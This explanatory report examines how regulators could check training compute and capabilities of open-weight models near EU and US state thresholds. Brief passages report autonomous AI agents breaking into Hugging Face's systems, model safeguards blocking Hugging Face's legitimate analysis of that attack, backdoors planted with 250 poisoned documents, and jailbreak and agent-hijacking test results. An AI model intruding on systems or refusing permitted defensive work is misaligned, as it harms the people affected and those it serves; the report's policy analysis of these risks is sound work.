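# Checking the training compute and capabilities of open-weight AI models near a regulatory threshold

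## Open-weight models, training compute and the legal thresholds

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by training, in which an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts them so that the model predicts the text better. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of work, and several laws now use the amount of computation to decide which models need the closest supervision. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) and 10^26 in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer whose model crosses a threshold takes on extra duties, and the developer usually calculates the total. Regulators would find that total hardest to check, and a mistake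 hardest to repair, when a model comes close to a threshold without officially crossing it and the developer plans to publish the weights.

### Weights and open release

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that is adjusted through training and helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The weights are stored as files. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up about a terabyte and fit on a consumer hard drive. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

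An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Many developers instead keep the parameters private and let customers use the model over the internet. "Open source" usually implies more than downloadable weights, and the difference matters because European law has an exemption for open-source models.

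A company cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. It can take down its own download page, but mirrors and private copies remain. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters or switch the model off, but it can do none of this for copies that others hold. It also cannot make users switch to a corrected version. Users can train the model further, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Open release makes testing easier for regulators, because any laboratory can test a published model without asking permission, but the results come too late to prevent the release.

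Under New York's statute, publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can give unreleased weights to an outside tester without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

### Counting training compute

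The unit in these laws is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which measures speed. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need almost eight hundred years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days.

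A fair estimate of training compute doesn't require monitoring the chips. For a language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit. The six is there because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the entries of the matrices are the model's parameters. A matrix W with m rows and n columns has mn parameters. For each token, the model multiplies W by an input x to get an output y = Wx. This takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2mn operations. This computation is called the forward pass, and it is the only kind a trained model does when it answers a question.

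Training adds a backward pass, which works out how far each number in the model contributed to the error in the prediction. For the same matrix the machine has to compute how the error changes with the input x, because the layer before needs that result, and how the error changes with W itself, because the adjustment of the weights depends on it. Each of these calculations again takes about mn multiplications and mn additions. The backward pass therefore costs 4mn, and the two passes together cost 6mn. Summing over every matrix in a model with N parameters, and over D training tokens, gives

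C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP.

The rule omits some computation. Language models also compare tokens with one another, and the computation this takes grows with the length of the passage the model handles at once, but it is a small addition for large models and ordinary lengths. Updating the weights adds a negligible amount per token because it happens once per batch of many thousands or millions of tokens. Some developers save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, so their chips perform closer to eight operations per parameter per token than six.

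Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two-thirds of the European threshold. The same model would reach the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens.

This arithmetic needs a correction for the many large open-weight models that have a mixture-of-experts design. A layer in such a model holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no multiplication for that token and are not adjusted in response to it. N in the formula is therefore the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token, which is usually a small share of the total. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, less than half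 the European threshold. Using the total number of parameters would give an incorrect figure of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in force.

The formula counts only the tokens entered into it, and developers tend to publish the token count for the main training run. They usually train the model further after that run, on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts, which takes two operations per active parameter per token, and is then trained on them, which takes six. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model had it write 10 trillion tokens of attempts and trained it on all of them, this stage would add 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 8 × 10^24. That would put the model near the European threshold without changing the token count for the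 main run.

The laws count these later stages. A recital in the explanatory preamble to the European Union's *AI Act* includes the computation used for all activities and methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The American statutes are worded differently but have a similar effect, and they count integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

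### The two tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets this definition in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to SCL's summary for technology lawyers, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider, the company or person legally responsible for placing the model on the market, then has the basic duties of Article 53: technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright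 policy and a public summary of the training content.

The European Union's *AI Act* has a stricter tier for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models for short. Article 51 places a model in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This comparison is hard to apply because the most advanced models keep changing, so a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

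Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, and the Act allows exceptions both above and below the threshold. A provider whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, it can submit arguments with the notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, based on the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts.

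That annex lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, for which the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training may serve as evidence. It also lists the model's types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and the tools it can use. The last criteria concern reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model, and it also counts registered end-users. The technical criteria suit open-weight models well enough. For example, a trillion-parameter model with a modest number of active parameters scores high on size even if its training compute is unremarkable. The reach criteria are a poor fit because people can download the weights without registering.

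Article 55 requires the provider of a model in the stricter tier to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Open-weight providers can also lose exemptions when a model enters the stricter tier. Below that tier, Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a model must have a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. In the European Commission's reading, a licence restricted to non-commercial use does not qualify.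 Article 54 also exempts qualifying providers outside the EU from appointing an authorised representative in the Union. The copyright policy and the training summary are required in both tiers.

Annex XI of the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the computational resources used for training, for example as a number of floating-point operations. Under the exemption, a provider that publishes its model under a qualifying licence, and believes that training took fewer than 10^25 operations, does not have to draw up this documentation, even though nobody can recall the model after publication.

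The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 2026, amended dozens of the law's articles but left these provisions (Articles 51 to 55, Articles 91 and 92 and Annex XIII) unchanged. It also kept the Commission's power to change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

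### What the Commission may demand below the line

The Commission has two main instruments for getting information about a general-purpose model. It matters a good deal here whether they work on a model believed to be below the threshold.

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned" for the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. Neither phrase mentions systemic risk, so the power also covers models below the threshold. An exempt open-source provider has no technical documentation to hand over, so a request to it would have to rely on the "additional information" wording. That wording seems broad enough to cover training compute, because the duty to notify the Commission depends on the compute figure and the Commission cannot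 assess compliance with that duty without it. Article 91 gives the Commission only the provider's own account, though a provider that supplies false or incomplete information risks a fine.

Under Article 92, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The first is to assess whether the provider complies with its obligations, "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". The second is to investigate systemic risks, but only those of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". For either purpose, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

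The Office can therefore evaluate a model below the threshold only to check whether the provider has met its obligations, and only after requesting information and finding the answer insufficient. It cannot test the model simply because it might be dangerous. On one reading, this obstacle is smaller than it looks. The duty to notify attaches to high-impact capabilities themselves, and exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. A provider whose model matches the most advanced ones on less compute would then be in breach if it did not notify, and a capability test would be a test of compliance. This reading follows the structure of Articles 51 and 52, but it is a lot to expect a provider to recognise unprompted that its model belongs in a tier whose numerical threshold it has not reached. Alternatively, the Commission could designate the model first, which would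 allow an evaluation on the systemic-risk ground. But designation requires evidence under Annex XIII, some of which an evaluation would have produced.

A second difficulty is that the Act may not apply to a model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A provider could therefore argue that Articles 91 and 92 do not cover an unpublished model. But the duty to notify arises as soon as a provider knows that its model *will* pass the threshold, which only makes sense if the Act applies before release. The Commission therefore has a stronger case for applying these articles to an unreleased model that is on course to pass the threshold than to one whose provider expects it to stay just below. Once the weights are public, the Office can download and test them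 like anyone else, so the limits of Article 92 matter much less.

The Omnibus did add stronger powers, but for supervising certain AI *systems*, meaning finished applications, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office may now enter business premises in the Union, examine and copy books and data, require explanations from staff, appoint outside auditors and order a company to retain documents. If a provider publishes weights and also runs a chatbot on them, the AI Office can inspect the chatbot, but the inspection has to concern the obligations that apply to that system. A provider that only publishes weights may have no system to inspect. Training compute is a property of the model, so inspectors would learn about it indirectly, if at all.

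### Three American state laws

California's governor signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, better known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, follow it closely. All three regulate "frontier models", general-purpose models above a compute threshold, and reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", whose revenue also exceeds a threshold.

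| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Yearly outside audit | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | more than $500 million a year | no | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | more than $500 million a year | no | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | more than $500 million a year | yes, from 2028 | January 1, 2027 |

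In each law, the compute figure includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Orrick's law firm briefing, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains this for California. Revenue means gross revenue in the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large technology group counts as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York first defined large developers by compute, then replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the final version, which gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

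A large frontier developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments whenever it deploys a new frontier model. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has far fewer obligations. In New York and Illinois, its transparency report has to include a website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, and its intended uses and restrictions, but need not include training compute. New York's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

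The Illinois audit is the only routine outside check in the three laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York require no such audit. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on risk frameworks and disclosure. But only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, and a developer enters that category by training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that says it stayed below that threshold never hires an auditor, so the audit cannot catch an undercount that keeps the company outside the law's scope.

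Unlike the EU, the three states define a frontier model by compute alone, and their definitions provide no way to designate a capable model below the compute threshold. California and Illinois mention such models in one clause, under which developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report safety incidents involving them. That clause applies only to companies that already have a frontier model.

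### A figure that only the provider can calculate

Which models count as near-threshold depends on the law. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the threshold for the stricter European tier but well below those in all three American statutes. In both systems, whether the extra duties begin depends on the provider's own calculation of training compute.

Suppose a provider estimates that its next open-weight model will take 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and plans to publish it under a qualifying open-source licence. In the EU, the provider must have a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It does not have to notify the Commission, document its training compute for the authorities or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there to answer questions. The statutes in the three American states do not apply because the model uses too little training compute.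 If the Commission requests information under Article 91, the provider replies with its own calculation, which reflects its decisions about which later stages of training to count.

An extra 12 per cent of compute would put this model over the European threshold. A stage of reinforcement learning could add that much, and an honest mistake in the count could be that large. This makes it a near-threshold model, meaning one whose declared or estimated compute is below the threshold but close enough that an error or further training could put it above. The provider also has reason to prefer the lower figure, since crossing the threshold brings the duties of Article 55 and ends the open-source exemption. If the provider's figure is wrong, these laws don't require anyone else to recalculate it before the weights are public.

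## Four views on how to check models near a threshold

Researchers, companies and think tanks have proposed roughly four kinds of response to this gap. The first group would keep relying on the compute that the provider declares and give the regulator better ways to question it. The second wants evidence that the provider does not control. The third would test what the model can do, and the fourth would leave open-weight models below the threshold alone. Almost all of them were writing about compute thresholds or open release in general, so their positions on a model just short of 10^25 FLOP whose weights are about to go public are partly inferred.

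### Rely on declared compute and the regulator's powers

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) makes the fullest argument for building supervision on declared compute. Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the opinions in it are theirs, not the Commission's.

A regulator choosing which models to supervise needs a measure that is available early. Most measures come too late, since benchmark scores do not exist until the model is trained and user numbers do not exist until it is on the market. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and knows it before release. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold falls mainly on the companies with the most money. Outsiders can check it too. An expert can redo the calculation, and a company that rents out chips might be able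 to confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Erben and colleagues admit that training compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and a worse one than it used to be, now that developers put more computation into synthetic data and into the model's reasoning at the time of use. They still think the alternatives do worse on timing, tracking cost and ease of checking.

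They recommend that providers calculate the declared figure in two ways and report both results, so that it can be checked. One calculation uses the formula based on parameters and tokens. The other multiplies the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak operations per second, and the share of that peak the chips actually achieved.

Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters and about 21 trillion training tokens. Ten thousand chips sustaining 400 trillion FLOP a second would perform that many in 26 days. If the provider's records show the chips running on the project for 35 days, they could have performed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the regulator has a reason to ask about the other nine days.

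The regulator would also look for models that perform unusually well for the compute their providers declared, and would give employees a protected channel to report figures they know are false. Such models should be easier to spot if they are open-weight, though only after release.

The Commission can already fine providers for false answers, and that power would back these checks. To understate its compute, a provider would need two false calculations that agreed with each other and fitted the model's performance, and every employee who knew the truth would have to stay silent. Relying on declarations makes sense if few companies would attempt this to stay out of a supervisory tier, and if most of those that did would get caught.

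Small errors matter less if the threshold is only a filter. Erben and colleagues point out that the Commission can still designate a model that falls below the threshold. They would use it to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold captures too many older models. If the Commission did so, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be at less than a tenth of the threshold, and the models near it would be much larger.

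Erben and colleagues do not claim that declarations are enough. They would like usage data from cloud companies, which the regulator may have no legal right to obtain, and a database of large computing clusters. They expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without new laws or international agreements. They worry partly about developers who hide a training run altogether. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, because publishing the weights reveals that the model exists, though a developer could still hide a stage of its training.

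### Demand evidence that the provider does not control

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari, who works in computing and engineering at the University of Chester, finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has established an independent technical means of confirming that a compute figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. They also cannot rule out that a developer avoided a threshold, for example by distributing training across reporting boundaries or by distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

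A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report large clusters, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that officials can run such a system. Nobody learned how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to mislead officials.

Asking for two calculations doesn't solve this, because the provider supplies the data for both. The chip-hours come from its logs and the token count from its training records. A provider could leave a stage of reinforcement learning out of both, by mistake or on purpose, and the two results would still agree. In the example of the 70-billion-parameter model, the regulator noticed the nine extra days only because they appeared in the provider's own records.

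Ansari's model for a better system is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its seals and cameras make it likely that inspectors will notice if a state diverts material, though they do not make diversion impossible. Ansari argues for the same standard in computing, so that tampering with the evidence leaves a trace even if a determined cheat can manage it. The survey divides possible cheats into commercial companies, non-state groups and governments. A provider just under the European threshold is usually a company that has a product to sell and could be fined, so it is presumably the easiest of the three to deter.

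Cloud companies already keep records of which chips each customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. But each company's records cover only its own customers, so they miss developers that train in their own data centres. Some researchers therefore propose building compute metering into the hardware. In work that Ansari summarises, Petrie proposed small security circuits spread across the chip, and later, with colleagues, a supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari says such metering still needs research. Aarne and colleagues, also cited in the survey, estimated that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for the hardware to become widespread enough. On those estimates, regulators who started today would wait between five and a half and eight years.

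Ansari treats the delay as a reason to hurry. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so a requirement on them would reach nearly every large developer, but more companies may be able to make these chips later.

Ansari's disagreement with Erben and colleagues is narrower than it looks. Erben and colleagues call compute externally verifiable because outsiders could check it with the right records. Ansari objects that no regulator has built a technical means of doing so. In practice, the two positions differ on how far a regulator can trust records that the provider keeps.

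Both positions also assume that an accurate figure is worth having, which Ansari questions. The survey's list of unproven assumptions behind the European law includes the idea that 10^25 FLOP separates high-risk models from lower-risk ones. If it doesn't, regulators could spend years developing a precise measure of compute that fails to identify the high-risk models.

### Test what the model can do

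An alternative is to measure capability directly. Microsoft argued for this in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025), a submission written while the Commission was still preparing the guidelines. Its German subsidiary sent the document to the economics ministry in Berlin on 23 June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

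Microsoft calls capability evaluations "the best metric" for how general and capable a model is. It argues that a compute threshold can catch too many models and miss those that achieve a lot with relatively little computation. It accepts the threshold for now because companies need legal certainty and benchmarks can't yet provide it. Models quickly reach the top scores, new benchmarks replace old ones, and nobody has standardised the methods. Microsoft therefore asks for a capability-based test as an optional alternative to the compute count and, like Erben and colleagues, wants a threshold of 10^26.

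One way to make such a test workable is to compare the model with one that has already been assessed. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the developer of a modified model did not have to repeat the safety work if, among other conditions, the model scored no higher than the assessed original on any leading benchmark of general capability. Microsoft wanted to require this only in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six, including scientific reasoning, long documents, software engineering, and autonomy and tool use. A majority rule seems risky because the danger may lie in one category. A modified model could match the original in four of the six, far exceed it in software engineering and autonomy, and still meet that condition.

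Microsoft wanted capability to determine which legal duties apply, while the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would make publication of the weights depend on it. The centre's *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes granting openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models would remain free for anyone to download. If a frontier model exceeded defined safety thresholds but had clear scientific value, its developer could restrict the weights to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment in which they never handle the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

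Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting risk thresholds and documenting the tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Each developer now decides for itself, so one company can publish a model with hardly any evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to publish. In mid-2025, for example, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks than Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had flagged as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk measures, so the case is good evidence that developers' practices are inconsistent but weak evidence that R1 was dangerous. They also worry that the EU's evaluators will examine closed models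 closely while giving equally capable open models little oversight.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a related position in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants testing to establish whether open weights add to the risk and whether developers can reduce it, instead of anyone assuming the answers in advance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it sells access to closed models, and some people have accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect that business. Amodei replies that the company has never advocated one.

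All these proposals need tests that can show, before release, what people will be able to do with the weights, including by training the model further. They also need a rule for choosing which models to test, because someone has to decide whether a model is "sufficiently capable" before anyone has examined it properly. The rule could use training compute, which would bring back the arguments about how to count it, or a quick set of screening tests.

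### Leave open models below the threshold alone

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, which appeared as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. The first signatories included Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

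The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not discuss compute thresholds or audits, so the case against auditing models below a threshold extends their general argument.

Much of that argument is economic. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training one from scratch, keep control of their own data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The part most relevant to audits is about safety. The signatories admit that open weights carry real risks, but they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them means one failure can do great damage. Anyone can examine an open-weight model, so many teams can look for its vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. By this reasoning, a few official auditors working for a few weeks would add little and would delay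 the wider inspection that begins on release.

The signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. In the same month, autonomous AI agents, later traced to OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes how safeguards on the leading models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Hugging Face completed the work on its own machines instead, using the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

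Small developers also have less money for audits. Microsoft, which organised the open letter, had raised a version of this problem a year earlier in its German submission. In one scenario for the guidelines, the Commission would add the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original. A small company that downloaded a model just below 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it slightly could then become the provider of a systemic-risk model, although it had barely changed the risk. It might not expect this, because the original provider has to disclose its compute only to the authorities. Microsoft added that some companies might skip minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

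Some opponents of regulation fear that regulators will change a threshold once it exists. In the summer of 2026, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would apply a framework like that of the California and New York laws nationwide. *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, describes an early analysis of the bill by a critic who conceded that it would not kill open source but condemned it because the regulator could move the thresholds. The European Commission's powers over the EU threshold could prompt the same fear.

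Mowshowitz dismisses this, arguing that no law can both guarantee everyone the right to publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. His argument seems correct against people who want an absolute right to publish, but it is weaker against those who would exempt only models below a sensible threshold.

Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its claims about access and customers' control, but he disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample is biology. He worries that a capable enough model could quickly help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

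Public inspection is also difficult, because a person can download the weights without being able to tell what is in them. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute which found that 250 poisoned training documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden vulnerability in the model. The think tank considers it challenging, if not impossible, to verify that an open-weight model contains no such malicious instructions. Nobody can recall the weights if researchers find a fault later. Leaving near-threshold models alone is therefore reasonable if public inspection finds serious problems before anyone exploits them, or if models of that size are too weak for the problems to matter much.

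The signatories do leave some room for testing. They praise rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and they support "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". A demonstrated harm could be one that a tester has shown to be possible or one that has already happened. Only the first reading would allow an audit before release. The signatories may not all agree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was open to mandatory testing before deployment, according to a reporter's account of his conversations in Congress that Mowshowitz reproduces.

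### Scheduled releases after independent evaluation

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed a condition for the antitrust safe harbour that the leading American laboratories are asking Congress for. This legal protection would let competitors cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In return, a laboratory that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

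The institute's main concern is competition with China. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5 per cent. The institute says this is partly because American releases are irregular and developers cannot plan around them. Under the bargain, supporters of open weights would get a commitment to scheduled releases instead of occasional ones, and those who want capability audits would get an outside test before each scheduled release. Publishing the schedule would give evaluators time to arrange staff and equipment.

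The institute also reports some evidence for judging open models one at a time. In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several with common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted at least as well as every DeepSeek model in tests of whether an attacker could hijack an agent built on the model. Having open weights therefore does not alone explain these differences. However, the tests were run on the models as released, before anyone had trained the resistance away.

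The institute itself says there is little room for the bargain, because the models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. A schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators, because a laboratory that had promised a model by a certain date would want it approved quickly. A more basic limit on the proposal as a way of checking near-threshold models is that it applies only to laboratories that want antitrust protection in the United States. Many providers of these models, including Chinese companies and small developers elsewhere, would have no reason to sign up.

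### The factual questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much delay to open research is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. But much of it is about questions that evidence could help answer.

- How accurately can an outsider calculate training compute from published weights and the provider's disclosures? If the error is much larger than the gap between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, nobody outside the company can say which side of the line the model is on.
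- Can a regulator check the provider's records against independent evidence with the tools that exist now? If so, there is less reason to wait for new chips.
- Is there a point at which the provider has finished nearly all the training, an auditor can run meaningful tests, and the weights are still secret? Every proposal for a check before release needs one.
- How often do models just below a threshold have dangerous capabilities? If the answer is almost never, extra audits would mostly waste money. If it is often, then a perfectly accurate compute figure would still let dangerous models through.
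- Do tests before release find what users can get out of a model after months of further training and with better tools?
- Can outside auditors work with secret weights without leaking them or exposing the developer's trade secrets? A leak would cause the irreversible release that the audit was meant to precede.
- Can a regulator make a provider in another country cooperate? Amodei thinks that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need the agreement of the Chinese government.

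## What can be calculated from published weights and disclosures

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters exactly. Training compute depends just as much on the number of training tokens, which the files don't record. To estimate training compute, an outsider needs the developer to disclose either the number of tokens or which chips it used and how long they ran. Erben and colleagues call the calculation from tokens the parameter-based method and the calculation from chips the hardware-based method. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers both.

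### The parameter-based method

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D estimates training compute in floating-point operations (C) from the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). For a model without experts, N is the number of entries in all its weight matrices, which a short program can count from the files. For a mixture-of-experts model, the analyst has to count the experts separately from the parts that every token passes through, because each token uses only some of the experts.

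One example is Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind the American dispute of July 2026. The model card from its developer, Moonshot AI, lists 93 layers. All but one contain 896 experts each, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. Experts of the type named in the card normally have three matrices, here with 3,584 × 3,072 entries each, giving each expert about 33 million parameters. Multiplying by 896 experts and 92 layers gives 2.72 trillion, nearly all of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. The 16 selected experts in each layer account for only 48.6 billion in total. Another 55 billion or so are in components that every token uses, such as the attention layers, bringing the active parameters to the 104 billion on the card.

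Before outsiders had Kimi K3's weights, they underestimated its active parameters at about 50 billion, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot had announced only the total of 2.8 trillion parameters and the ratio of 16 experts in 896. Multiplying the two gives 50 billion, so the outsiders may have applied the ratio to all the parameters and overlooked the components that every token uses. Any compute estimate based on their figure would have been about half the correct one.

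D, the number of training tokens, has to come from the developer. At each training step, the model processes a batch of passages before the algorithm adjusts the weights. D is the number of steps times the number of passages in a batch times the length of a passage in tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives these details for two Japanese models. The smaller has 8.59 billion parameters, all active, and the larger has 32.14 billion, of which 3.83 billion are active. In the first phase of training, the smaller model took 3 million steps and the larger took 1.5 million steps with bigger batches, so both processed 6.3 trillion tokens. A second phase added 4.2 trillion for each. Applied to the active parameters, the formula gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model and 2.4 × 10^23 for the larger. The larger model used less than half the compute, although it has almost four times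 as many parameters in total.

The developers also published the complete training configurations, so anyone can redo the multiplication. This would expose an arithmetic error, but it can't confirm that the actual training runs followed those configurations.

Even an accurate token count can mislead an outsider, because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Motif 3's developers trained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) calculates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers compared. The correct D is the count from the model's own tokenizer, since each of those tokens requires one pass through the model. Someone who knew only the amount of text and converted it with one of those other tokenizers would overestimate Motif 3's compute by at least a fifth.

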